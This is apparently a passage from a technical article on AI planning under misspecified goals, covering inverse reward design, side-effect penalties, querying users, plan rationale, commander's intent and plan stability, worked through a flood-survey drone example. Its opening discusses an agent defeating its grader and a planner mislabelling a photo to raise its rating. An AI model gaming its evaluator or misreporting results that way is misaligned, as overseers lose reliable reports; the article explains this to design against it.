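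Supporters of the argument answer that a grade-seeking agent has an incentive to defeat the grader even when the designer has built exactly what was intended, whereas a diamond-seeking agent does not. Critics respond that a grader built exactly as intended would have no errors to exploit. The two sides disagree about whether it is easier to get the grader nearly right or the agent's own aim nearly right, and the argument alone can't settle that.

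A planner can avoid the simplest version of the problem by scoring the outcomes it predicts rather than the rating it expects to receive. Suppose the county's software rates each flight by counting the bridge names attached to its pictures. A planner that scores plans by their expected rating would gain by labelling a second picture of B as E, but the false label would gain it nothing if it scored plans by which bridges it predicts the engineer will be able to see.

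### Treating the specification as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a planner treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer who expects a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths may write a reward that ignores lava. A reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour on lawns and paths, so the robot can't tell which reward the designer meant.

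In their method, inverse reward design, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, w · φ. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and M̃ the environment the designer had in mind. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's routes when it optimises w̃ in M̃. The probability that the designer actually wants the weights w is then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃) · P(w) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief about w before it sees the reward, and β is how good it thinks the designer is at writing rewards. Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so w becomes more likely only if the chosen reward leads to behaviour that scores well under w compared with the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that the designer picks a reward that leads to nearly the best behaviour in the training environment.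 Because that environment has no lava, the entry for lava in φ̃ is zero. If the robot's initial beliefs about the different weights are independent, it learns nothing about the weight on lava.

The robot also has to act on that uncertainty. Maximising the average over all the possible rewards is the same as planning with the average reward, which throws the uncertainty away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of likely weights and choose the route whose worst score is highest:

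maximise over routes ξ: min over sampled w of w · φ(ξ)

In the flood survey, suppose the drone can photograph B, D and E by crossing the evacuee camp, or only B and D by going round it. The planner assigns equal probability to 0 and 30 points as the right penalty for crossing.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 30 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the camp | 75 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Go round | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

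A planner that averages crosses the camp, and a planner that looks at the worst case goes round.

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The designer's version was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test version added 5% lava. In the simplest set-up, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had written its reward without lava in mind. In a second, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both set-ups, the robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally.

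In two harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no lava detector. The method still worked well when the designer's reward depended directly on those numbers. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

These tests show that the mechanism works in a small simulated world. No human designers took part, and the error model is simple. If the designer's true reward isn't among the possibilities considered, the inference can't find it. In worst-case planning, shifting all the features by a constant can also change which route the robot chooses, so it needs a reference point. The average features from training worked best in these tests. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several versions of the cautious step, including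 taking the worst case separately for each state or over the whole route.

Caution can also make a planner miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. They expected it to be important to ask the designer follow-up questions. In the camp example, an answer about the penalty would raise the expected value from 60 points to 65, because the drone could then cross if the penalty were 0 and go round otherwise.

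To use this idea when revising its plan, a planner needs to know which situations the author considered. When the county saves the specification, it could include the maps it checked. The planner would then treat anything on the new route that wasn't on those maps as having an unknown penalty rather than none.

### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to charge the planner for changing things, whether or not anyone has listed them. The planner maximises

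u(π) − λ · d(sπ, s₀)

where u(π) is the value of the listed aims under plan π, sπ is the state the plan leads to, s₀ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never existed. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, instead penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals.

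If the baseline is the starting state, the planner is penalised for changes that would have happened anyway. A planner that controlled a floodgate would then have a reason to stop the river rising or falling, even where that did harm. Using what would have happened without the planner as the baseline avoids this, but the planner then has to predict it.

Revising the plan can also weaken the penalty. Suppose a robot moves a box out of its way and intends to put it back. If it replans halfway through and takes the current state as its new baseline, it is no longer penalized for leaving the box out of place. The planner should keep the original baseline throughout the task.

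A general penalty applies to wanted and unwanted changes alike. Reopening a road is a large change, but it is what the county wants from the survey. With a small λ the planner may still damage something important, and with a large one it may do nothing useful.

The penalty also covers only what the planner's model can represent. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model doesn't include that effect. A penalty based on that model would not count the dirt. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* proposes learning from user feedback and altering the environment, which here could mean rolling up the rug first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory supports an ideal version of the penalty, in which nothing unlisted changes, but they expect it to remain hard to build reliably.

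### Asking which unlisted things may change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, start from a stricter rule: an agent should change only the features the user has explicitly permitted it to change. This can rule out good plans, so the agent may ask the user about a few of the other features. It chooses questions that minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is the value of the best plan the user would have permitted minus the value of the plan the agent ends up with.

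Suppose the drone already has permission to fly to B and D, worth 55 points. Crossing the camp would let it visit B, D and E, worth 75. Crossing a rail yard would let it visit A, B and D, worth 79 after the heron penalty. The drone has time to ask one question.

| Question | Worst outcome | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| May I cross the camp? | The answer is no, but the yard was allowed | 79 − 55 = 24 |
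| May I cross the yard? | The answer is no, but the camp was allowed | 75 − 55 = 20 |

The planner should ask about the yard. Unlike the value-of-information rule in the previous section, this approach doesn't require an estimate of how likely the county is to say yes. That is useful for things the user has never mentioned, but the planner may use its question on a permission it has almost no chance of getting.

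*On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), by the same researchers, reports that its method is much faster than a more exhaustive search for the best questions, and that its questions are much better than those from the best known heuristic. These results don't show how well people answer the questions. For instance, the county might allow a flight over the camp at 100 metres but object to one at 20, so a simple yes could still mislead the planner.

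Sometimes a planner starts without any plan it knows to be safe. In an example from *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a robot has to reach a switch, but every path affects something, such as a carpet it might dirty or a box it would have to move. The robot asks whether it may affect these things until it either finds a permitted path or proves that there isn't one, using as few questions as possible on average. A drone already in the air could find out too late that no route is permitted, so the county should settle before take-off which route home is always allowed.

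Like side-effect penalties, these questions depend on the planner's model. If a robot's model doesn't include the marks its wheels leave, the robot won't ask whether it may mark the carpet.

### Comparing the plan with what the user expected

People choose aims partly by imagining what the planner will do with them. The county may have left out the herons because every route on its map ran north of the colony. The stated aims would then be adequate only if the drone flew where the county expected. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) analyzes misspecified rewards in terms of such mismatches between what the user expects and what the planner does. Inverse reward design, by contrast, relies on the designer being able to roughly predict how the agent will behave in the environment the designer had in mind. A user with an old map or a wrong idea of the drone's range can't make that prediction.

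The planner can look for a mismatch by planning twice with the same aims, first on the user's map and then on the current one. Suppose the drone spends no time over the heron colony in the first plan and eight minutes there in the second. The planner can point out the difference before take-off and ask whether it matters, even though the specification doesn't mention herons. The county can also write down a few expectations, such as the drone staying north of the river, and have the planner check every revised plan against them.

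Expectations make poor hard goals because they often concern the method rather than the purpose. The county also expected a picture of bridge C, but the planner had no reason to abandon the survey when that bridge collapsed. When a new plan would break an expectation, the planner should ask about it if there is time. Otherwise, it should prefer a plan that breaks fewer expectations if the loss of value is small.

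A county that doesn't know about a camp can't expect a drone to avoid it. But if the county expected the drone to stay north of the river and the camp is to the south, it would still get a warning.

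## Recording what each step is for

When conditions change, the planner has to work out which of its old steps still matter. It can't tell from a bare list of actions that the drone climbs before bridge B to clear a power line. A rationale is a record of what each step is for and which conditions it relies on. The planner already works out most of this when it chooses the steps, so it can save the record as it goes.

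### Triangle tables

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, gave STRIPS such a record and named it a triangle table. It has one row for each step and a last row for the goal. Each row lists the conditions that the step needs, and the columns show where those conditions come from. Here is their plan for fetching a box from the next room, leaving out any effects that nothing relies on:

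| | From the starting state | From step 1 | From step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: robot goes through the door to room 2 | Robot is in room 1; door joins rooms 1 and 2 | | |
| Step 2: robot pushes the box through the door to room 1 | Box is in room 2; door joins rooms 1 and 2 | Robot is in room 2 | |
| Goal: a box in room 1 | The object is a box | | Box is in room 1 |

A program called PLANEX used the table to carry out the plan. Before each action, it looked for the latest point from which the rest of the plan would work. Starting at step i requires everything in row i and the rows below it, except what step i and later steps will supply. Fikes and colleagues termed this set of conditions the i-th kernel. PLANEX checked the kernels from the goal backwards:

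- If the box is already in room 1, stop.
- Otherwise, if the robot and the box are both in room 2, push the box.
- Otherwise, if the robot is in room 1 and the box is in room 2, go through the door.
- Otherwise, ask STRIPS for a new plan.

If the robot gets stuck in the doorway and stays in room 1, PLANEX tries the door again. If somebody else has moved the box to room 1, PLANEX does nothing. In the earlier light-switch plan, the robot climbs onto a box and straight off again before pushing it. PLANEX would skip the climb because the conditions for pushing the box already hold once the robot reaches it.

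STRIPS also replaced particular rooms and doors with variables wherever the plan would still work. So if the robot strays into room 3, which has its own door to room 2, PLANEX can use that door for step 1 without making a new plan.

PLANEX can skip ahead only to a point from which all the remaining steps work as written. That makes it hard to cut a step out of the middle of a plan.

### Causal links in the flood survey

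A causal link records that one step makes a condition p true for a later step that needs it. Austin Tate introduced causal links in 1977 for a planner called NONLIN. They don't require a fixed sequence, so they also suit plans that leave the order of some steps open.

This example uses the part of the drone's original, calm-weather plan from bridge A to bridge D. The drone starts with its wide lens on and needs its zoom lens for C.

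| Step | What it makes true | What relies on that |
|---|---|---|
| Climb to 100 metres | Drone is high up | Flight from A to B, to clear a power line; picture of C, to fit in the whole bridge |
| Fly from A to B | Drone is at B | Picture of B; flight from B to C |
| Photograph B | County has a picture of B | Aim for B |
| Switch to the zoom lens | Zoom lens is on | Picture of C |
| Fly from B to C | Drone is at C | Picture of C; flight from C to D |
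| Photograph C | County has a picture of C | Aim for C |
| Switch to the wide lens | Wide lens is on | Picture of D |
| Fly from C to D | Drone is at D | Picture of D; flight on to E |
| Photograph D | County has a picture of D | Aim for D |

While the drone is still at A, the road crew reports that C has collapsed. Somebody adds the fact `(settled C)`, which satisfies the aim for C without a picture. The planner can then find the steps that have lost their point:

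1. Delete every link to an aim that no longer needs the plan.
2. Drop any step that nothing relies on, and delete the links leading into it. Repeat until there are no such steps left.
3. Check whether each remaining step makes something true that would be true without it. If so, drop that step and go back to 2.

The planner first removes the picture of C, then the switch to the zoom lens. The wide lens now stays on, so the drone doesn't need to switch back to it. The planner keeps the climb because the drone still has to clear the power line.

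The flights from B to C and from C to D also remain in the plan, since the second starts where the first ends. But they now only get the drone from B to D. The planner can determine that it should look for a direct flight, but this requires a search because the links don't contain one. PLANEX, by contrast, would still have flown the drone to C, because the rest of its plan starts there.

Links also protect the steps that remain. Suppose the revised plan has the drone descend to 40 metres to get out of the wind. If it does this between the climb and the flight to B, it will hit the power line. The link between those two steps shows that the drone has to stay high until it reaches B, so the planner should put the descent after the flight.

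### Task hierarchies

A planner can also record which larger task each step belongs to. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planners start with a broad task, such as surveying the bridges, and use methods to break it into smaller ones until only actions remain. Each method can have its own conditions, so a method for surveying C might apply only while the engineer doesn't know the state of the bridge. Its steps would be switching to the zoom lens, flying to C, taking the picture and switching back.

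When the method's condition fails, all four steps lose their justification together, so the planner doesn't have to work out separately that the second lens change is pointless. But cutting a branch can remove something another branch was using. If D also needed the zoom lens and the plan left it on after C, cutting the survey of C would leave the drone at D with the wrong lens, and the planner could detect this only from a causal link.

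*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) examines SHOPFixer, a program that uses both kinds of record. When something unexpected happens, SHOPFixer looks for the first action or method whose conditions will fail. It leaves the completed steps alone and replans from a higher point in the hierarchy. Another program, IPyHOPPER, simulates the remaining actions and accepts the plan if they all run. IPyHOPPER would accept the old survey plan, because a drone can photograph a collapsed bridge.

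SHOPFixer would detect the problem only if the report came early enough. Zaidins and colleagues attach a method's conditions to its first step, so if the drone has already switched lenses for C, the check no longer applies to the flight or the picture. To stop halfway through a task that has become pointless, a planner has to keep checking the task's conditions until the task ends.

The researchers tested these programs on standard planning problems, with one random disturbance in each run. On problems about Mars rovers, SHOPFixer failed about a third as often as IPyHOPPER. The 20 rover problems get progressively larger, and on the last one SHOPFixer repaired the plan every time, while IPyHOPPER did so 36% of the time. On easier satellite problems, both programs repaired every plan and IPyHOPPER was generally faster, because keeping the extra record takes time. The programs also search in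 different ways, so not all of SHOPFixer's advantage comes from its records.

A hierarchy can also be too strict. In one satellite problem, an instrument lost its calibration just before an observation, and the domain's methods allowed only one calibration per observation. A third program found no repair because it required the whole flight to be one the methods could have produced from the start. The other two programs calibrated the instrument again.

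### Watching the reasons for rejecting alternatives

*Rationale in planning* (Polyak and Tate, 1998) reviews plan rationale under three headings: causality, dependencies and decisions. Links and hierarchies explain how the chosen steps fit together, but not why the planner chose them over others. If that reason no longer holds, the current plan may still work while the planner overlooks a better one.

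*Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planner that, each time it makes a choice, sets up monitors on the facts that influenced it. Some monitors cover conditions that the current plan relies on, and others cover conditions that counted against the alternatives. For instance, if a helicopter is going to land in Pittsburgh because Washington is covered in fog, the planner watches for fog in Pittsburgh and for clear skies in Washington.

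Veloso and colleagues distinguish three kinds of condition worth watching. A *subgoal* is something the planner could bring about itself, such as having a truck in the right place. A *usability condition*, such as the weather, is outside its control. A *quantified condition* covers everything of a certain kind, so if all packages in Pittsburgh have to be on a truck, the planner watches for new packages. A change in any of these can suggest one of three responses:

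| Response | Example from the flood survey |
|---|---|
| Add steps | The county adds a sixth bridge to the list of those it needs checked |
| Cut steps | A helicopter crew sends its own picture of B |
| Jump to an alternative | The wind drops and reopens the route through A, B and D |

In the researchers' main experiment, the planner had to build a chain of up to 30 steps. While it was working, they changed the situation so that a single step would do. The planner with monitors detected the change and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the change came late. In another test, they removed a condition that the first plan relied on. The planner switched to a plan that worked when it had monitoring, but produced a faulty one without it.

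These tests show that the method can work, but not how often it would help. The researchers built the problems around changes the monitors could detect, and checking the monitors added very little overhead. The planner also had no good way to decide whether a change was worth acting on, which the next section discusses. Dannenhauer and Cox later applied the technique to a hierarchical planner and connected its monitors to the system that interprets what the agent perceives.

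The 1998 monitors watched facts that were either true or false and ignored differences in the cost of actions. A planner with weighted aims can also record the threshold at which its choice would change. When the route through A, B and D closed, the drone chose B, D, E, at 75 points, over A, D, E, at 74. The value of A, D, E is 90 points minus two for each minute of low flight over the herons, so it becomes the better plan if the crossing takes less than 7.5 minutes. The planner can save that figure and reconsider only if it finds a crossing shorter than that.

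### Where causal records stop

The forward links from each step in the survey end at an aim, such as getting a picture of C. They show how switching lenses helps to get that picture, but not why anyone wanted it.

The drone could drop C because the specification counted `(settled C)` as a substitute for a photograph. If the aim had been `(photographed C)` alone, every step on the way to C would still have had a complete justification after the collapse. A rationale monitor would not have helped either, because the planner never used the bridge's condition to make a choice.

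One remedy is to extend the chain. The picture of D shows the engineer whether D is safe, which helps her choose a road, which lets traffic through. But any chain has to stop somewhere, and the planner again won't be able to explain the last entry. A sensible place to stop is a decision that a particular person will make, because the planner can often find out whether a result would still affect that decision.

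### Commander's intent

Armies record purposes because they expect plans to fail. An order usually includes a statement of the commander's intent, which gives the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation that should exist when it ends. If the rest of the order no longer fits the circumstances, subordinates should be able to use this statement to decide what to do.

Writing a useful statement of purpose is harder than it sounds. At a US Army training exercise, a brigade commander wrote a long statement that mostly described where each unit should go and what it should do there. When one of his battalion commanders asked him to clarify that battalion's mission, he answered that if the battalion failed, another unit would not be able to get through. That other unit was the brigade's main effort, so the battalion commander learned much more about how to adapt from this answer than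 from the written statement.

Shattuck and Woods's study, published in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well intent statements work when something unexpected happens. Shattuck describes the method in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*. Four US Army battalions took part, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. They spent a week writing their own orders, including a statement of intent, and the company commanders then spent a week writing theirs.

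An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders first explained how they expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders then gave their answers, and the battalion commanders judged whether those answers matched what they had expected.

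Seventeen of the 32 answers counted as matches, or 53%. In three of those cases, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In three more, the answer was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. That leaves 11 real matches, or 34%.

The company commanders had served under their superiors for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. Those who matched had worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, consulted the intent statement and recognised that they needed to coordinate with neighbouring units. The others generally didn't refer to the statement, and some stuck to their assigned mission even though events elsewhere had put the larger objective at risk. In some cases, the two commanders disagreed about what a military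 term such as "delay" meant.

This was a small study with no comparison group, so it can't show whether the officers would have done worse without a statement of intent. It does show that including one in the order is not enough. According to Shattuck, the statement contained enough information to guide the answer to both situation reports. A planner therefore needs to consult the purpose whenever it revises its plan, and the user needs to check that the planner understands that purpose the same way they do.

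### Intent in network management

Computer networks use the same word for something closer to a specification. Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Intent-Based Networking*, set out to clarify the term, which people in the industry often confuse with "policy". A policy says what to do in given circumstances, such as sending video traffic down a second cable when the first is full. An intent states the outcomes that the network should deliver and leaves the method open. (The document, also known as RFC 9315, is informational and not an internet standard.)

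Suppose a company wants the delay between two offices to stay below 50 milliseconds. The management software chooses routes and settings to achieve this, and keeps measuring the delay afterwards. If traffic grows a little each week, the delay may creep up until it passes the limit, even though no cable has failed and nobody has changed a setting. Clemm and colleagues call this intent drift, and the software has to detect it by comparing the results with the stated intent.

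A drone can drift too, for example if a slightly stronger headwind makes every leg of its flight two minutes longer. It still reaches each bridge and takes each picture, so every causal link holds, but its expected landing time slips from 15:54 to 16:04. To detect this, the planner has to keep predicting the final outcome as well as checking the conditions for the next step.

But network intents, like causal links, don't record why an outcome is wanted, and that reason should be recorded too. If the company wanted a short delay so that staff could make video calls, and then closed one of the offices, the software would go on protecting a connection that nobody used.

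### A written form for purposes

The cases so far suggest five questions to answer for each goal. Here they are for the bridge survey, assuming that each bridge carries a different road:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who will use the result? | The county engineer |
| For what decision? | Which road to reopen |
| By when? | 17:00 today |
| What would make it useless? | The engineer already knows whether the bridge is usable; the road beyond it is impassable; the picture doesn't show the deck; she has already chosen a road |
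| What would serve instead? | A picture from another crew taken since the flood; a report from someone at the bridge; a distant view that shows the whole deck |

The form has no space for key tasks because the plan and its causal links already contain the method, and because the brigade commander's statement gave the method in place of the purpose.

Each answer gives the planner something to check. The planner can mark a bridge as settled when one of the recorded reasons a picture might be useless comes true for it, or when a substitute arrives, such as a helicopter crew's picture of A. If the engineer chooses a road at 15:00, the drone can come home.

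No such list will be complete, so the form begins with the user and the decision. If police close the road over E for a crime scene, which none of the listed reasons quite covers, the planner can rely on those first two answers, or at least recognize that it should ask.

When a result has more than one user, each user needs a separate form. Suppose the county's repair team wants a picture of C to estimate the cost of rebuilding it, and needs the estimate by Friday. The picture then becomes useful, but it can wait for another flight, so the drone should still use today's battery on the bridges the engineer is asking about. A plain list of five wanted pictures would not show this difference in urgency.

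Hard limits need their purpose recorded too, because the reason for a limit determines who can relax it. If the 16:00 landing is for the engineer, the form names her as the user and lists pictures sent by radio as a substitute. If it is for the rescue helicopters, the form names the air controller as the user and lists no substitute.

No study has tested this form, and filling it in takes time. For a goal the planner is unlikely to have to give up or replace, the user's name and a telephone number may be enough.

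The form also doesn't give the planner permission to do anything. A report from someone at the bridge would serve the engineer as well as a picture, but that doesn't entitle the planner to order a road crew to go there. A later section covers what to do when the purpose calls for something the user hasn't allowed.

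## Deciding when to revise and what may change

No flight goes exactly to plan. The drone may reach bridge B forty seconds late, or the battery may show 71% when the planner predicted 72%. Replanning after every such difference would take up most of the planner's time, and the engineer could not rely on anything it had told her, but a planner that ignored every difference would still send the drone to a bridge that had collapsed.

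### Measuring whether a plan still fits

One possible trigger is a measure of how well the current plan fits what the user asked for. The planner revises when the fit becomes poor. Shaikh and Goodrich, in *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (2020), compare two such measures for a robot that has to cross a map quickly, safely and without enemies seeing it. Each path has a payoff from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the user's intent I is a list of numbers on the same scale. Their earlier work used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the intent and the payoffs p:

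cos(I, p) = Σ Iₖpₖ / (‖I‖ ‖p‖)

It equals 1 when the payoffs are in the same proportions as the intent.

Suppose the user cares mostly about speed, so the intent is 0.1 for stealth and 0.9 for speed. The robot sets off on a path with exactly those payoffs, and the enemies then move away from the path. The first three rows below follow the researchers' example. The fourth is an extra case in which the path gets worse on both criteria.

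| Path | Stealth | Speed | Cosine | Relaxation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | None |
| Enemies moving away | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.99 | None |
| Enemies far away | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | None |
| Half as good as at the start | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 50% |

In the third row, the path is as fast as it was at the start and much stealthier, but its cosine has fallen to 0.85. A robot that replanned whenever the cosine dropped below 0.9 would stop to replace a path that had only improved. In the fourth row, the path has lost half its payoff on both criteria, but the robot would keep following it because the cosine is still 1.

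The last column shows the researchers' alternative, the intent threshold margin. It treats the intent as a set of minimum levels and measures how far the user would have to lower them to accept the path. With a relaxation of εₖ on each criterion, a path qualifies if

pₖ ≥ Iₖ − εₖ for every k

The margin is the smallest relaxation at which the path qualifies. Shaikh and Goodrich relax every criterion by the same percentage of its level in the intent, so a relaxation of 50% would admit a path with 0.05 for stealth and 0.45 for speed. A path that meets or exceeds the intent on every criterion has a margin of zero.

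The margin does not reward exceeding the minimum levels, which is a common drawback of using such levels. If a much better path opens up, the current path's margin stays at zero, so the robot has no reason to look for it. The payoffs also need fixed ranges, because rescaling them during the journey would make the current path look slower whenever the robot found a faster one.

To test the margin, they recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 47. Each person saw nine maps with four paths on each, and ranked the paths by how well they matched an instruction such as "go quickly". The ranks from the margin correlated closely with people's average ranks (0.91) and less closely with individual rankings (0.71 on average).

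That is decent evidence that the margin ranks paths sensibly, but it is not evidence that the margin is a better trigger than the cosine. The two measures ranked the paths the same way on eight of the nine maps and differed only in the order of the middle two paths on the ninth. The maps were also static. The argument for using the margin as a trigger therefore rests on examples like the one in the table.

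### Interrupting the user

Shaikh and Goodrich, in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning* (2019), compared three occasions on which a robot might stop and offer its user a new path: at regular intervals, when the cosine showed a mismatch, or when the robot had found a detour, meaning a route that passes the obstacles on a different side. Another 50 people looked at three still images of each kind and rated, from 1 (extremely) to 5 (not at all), how satisfied they were that the robot had asked for advice and how likely they would be to recommend the new path.

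The ratings in the paper's table average 2.87 for regular stops, 2.01 for mismatches and 1.81 for detours, though the text gives 1.82 for mismatches. People seem to have objected to regular stops mainly when the old path was still good. In one of the three images, most people favoured the new path, and satisfaction with the interruption averaged 2.04, about as good as for mismatches. With so few images, the averages depend heavily on which moments the researchers chose.

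A planner should probably check its plan often but interrupt the user only when it has found something. It should look for better options as well as signs of trouble, since people welcomed the detours most.

### Why plans should resist change

In 1987, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that agents with limited time need some resistance to reconsidering their plans. Leask explains the reasoning in *GROVE*, a thesis on how software agents should revise their intentions. An agent that weighed every alternative before every action would never finish deliberating. An agent that commits to a partial plan only has to consider options compatible with that plan, and it can leave the details until it needs them. This works only if the agent keeps its commitments until it has a good reason to drop them.

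Leask illustrates good and bad reasons for revision with a Mars rover that is collecting rocks for a bin. As the rover backs up to the bin, its wheels slip and a rock falls in. The rover should drop its intention to deposit that rock, because the rock is already there. Another rock falls on the ground, where the rover can still pick it up, so the rover should keep the goal and change the plan. It should give up on a stone it had gone to fetch that turned out to be the tip of a huge boulder. Leask adds that progress on an intention is no reason to keep it if an incompatible alternative is better overall.

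Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) sets out formal conditions for dropping a goal. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* summarises two kinds of commitment in that theory. A fanatically committed agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal has come true or never can. An agent with a relativized commitment may also drop the goal when it believes some other specified condition holds.

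The two tests in Rizzo and colleagues' rescue boat are fanatical, and a drone that used them would still photograph C after the collapse. A relativized commitment avoids this if the county specifies the right condition for dropping the goal, such as the engineer already knowing whether the bridge is usable. The written form in the previous section lists these conditions under "What would make it useless?"

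All of these conditions depend on the agent's beliefs, which can be wrong. For example, the road crew might have reported the wrong bridge. The planner should therefore record each goal it drops and its reason for dropping it, so that it can restore the goal if the reason turns out to be false.

### Bold and cautious planners

In a 1991 experiment, how often a planner should check for such a reason depended on how quickly its world changed. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points at holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time on deliberation that changed nothing. In a fast-changing world, the bold agents kept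 heading for holes that had disappeared, so the cautious agents did better.

The trade-off comes down to a simple rule. If p is the chance that reconsidering would lead to a better plan, g is the average gain when it does, and c is the cost of reconsidering, the planner should reconsider when

p · g > c

Suppose the drone has to hover for 20 seconds to replan, and each minute of hovering loses the county one point, so c is a third of a point. If a useful revision gains eight points on average, replanning is worthwhile when the chance of finding one exceeds 1/24, or about 4%. After each leg of the flight, that chance might be 1% on a calm day and 10% on a gusty day. The drone should therefore be bold on the calm day, keeping to its plan, and cautious on the gusty day, replanning after each leg.

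A trigger lets the planner tell, with little computation, when p has risen. Most legs of the flight end with nothing worth reconsidering, but p is much higher just after a road crew reports a collapse or the margin rises above zero. The best triggers are the thresholds that the planner saved when it chose its plan, such as how short the heron crossing must be for A, D, E to become the better choice.

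Modern planners can often work while the vehicle keeps moving, so planning causes almost no delay. In Shaikh and Goodrich's design, for example, a replanner runs in the background throughout the journey. But switching plans still creates work for people who have to check the new plan or have made arrangements around the old one.

### Repairing a plan or starting again

Once the planner has decided to revise, it can plan afresh from the current state or repair the old plan by changing the parts that no longer work. In 1995, Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved that repairing a plan is, in the worst case, as hard as making a new one. Repair can be harder if the planner has to keep as much of the old plan as possible, because it must then work out how much it can keep as well as find a plan that works.

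Worst-case results are a poor guide to typical performance. In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared plan repair with planning afresh. Their repair method was built on LPG, a planner that searches by making local changes to a draft plan. They found that repair kept more of the old plan. According to Zaidins and colleagues, it was also faster.

"Stability" here means how similar the new plan is to the old one. The usual measure of the difference between an old plan π and a new plan π′ is the number of steps that appear in only one of them:

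D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

Fox and colleagues' style of repair tends to keep this number low but doesn't guarantee the minimum. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022) introduced the first method that guarantees it, which rewrites the repair problem as an ordinary planning problem.

Talamadupula (2014) points out in *Planning Challenges in Human-Robot Teaming* that the measure ignores order. If only photographs count as steps, visiting B, D and E is at distance 0 from visiting them in reverse order. One remedy is to count differences in causal links instead. Counting the flights between bridges as steps also helps, since most of them change when the order does.

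### Commitments to other people

Stability is valuable only as a means to other goals. Talamadupula distinguishes two reasons for it, which call for different plans. One is that it reduces the effort of checking a new plan. For example, mission controllers have to approve every change to a Mars rover's plan, and they have less to check if most of it is familiar. The other is that people and machines may be relying on something in the old plan.

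In his example, a traveller flies from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas, where a friend plans to meet her at the airport. She is committed to the meeting, so if a cheaper fare appears, any route that includes the meeting will do. The planner should preserve the meeting rather than as many of the old flights as possible.

A planner can express both reasons as penalties. Suppose the drone is due to photograph B, D and E in that order. A road crew will be at E at 14:00 to hold up a scale marker, which the engineer would like but can do without. Take-off is then delayed by twenty minutes. If the drone keeps to its order, it will miss the crew, but if it visits E first, it will arrive in time. Meanwhile the wind has dropped, so the drone could instead photograph A, B and D in that order. Each plan has seven steps, four flights and three photographs. The county sets a penalty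 of 0.75 points for each step added or removed, and 10 points for missing the crew.

| Plan | Net benefit | Steps changed | After the charge for steps | After both charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 79 | 8 | 73 | 63 |
| B, D, E, missing the crew | 75 | 0 | 75 | 65 |
| E, D, B, meeting the crew | 75 | 8 | 69 | 69 |

With no penalties, the planner picks A, B, D. The penalty for changed steps makes it keep the old plan, which leaves the crew at E with a marker and no drone. Only the penalty for missing the crew makes it change the order.

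Each charge should reflect a burden on somebody. If nobody has to check the new route, the charge for changed steps should be zero. If the planner can radio the crew before they set out, the charge for missing them might fall from 10 points to 1. The old order then has the highest score again, with 74 points against 72 for A, B, D and 69 for E, D, B.

Talamadupula builds this into a planner by turning the penalties into soft goals. He copies each step of the old plan, gives the copy an extra effect recording that the planner has used it, and makes that effect a soft goal. He also turns each commitment into a soft goal for whatever the other people are relying on. These goals have to be soft because the change in circumstances may have made some commitments impossible to keep.

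He tested three versions of replanning on 48 problems about an automated warehouse, where packages fell off their carriers and vehicles broke down. One version planned afresh, one favoured similarity to the old plan, and one favoured keeping commitments. Planning afresh was orders of magnitude faster. The similarity version kept more of the old steps than the other two but generally broke the most commitments, which can happen because a preserved step may no longer do what others were relying on, and the few steps that change may be the important ones.

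Fox and colleagues' planner edits the old plan, while Talamadupula's builds a new one with an extra soft goal for every old step, which makes the problem much bigger. This difference may explain why their findings about speed seem to conflict.

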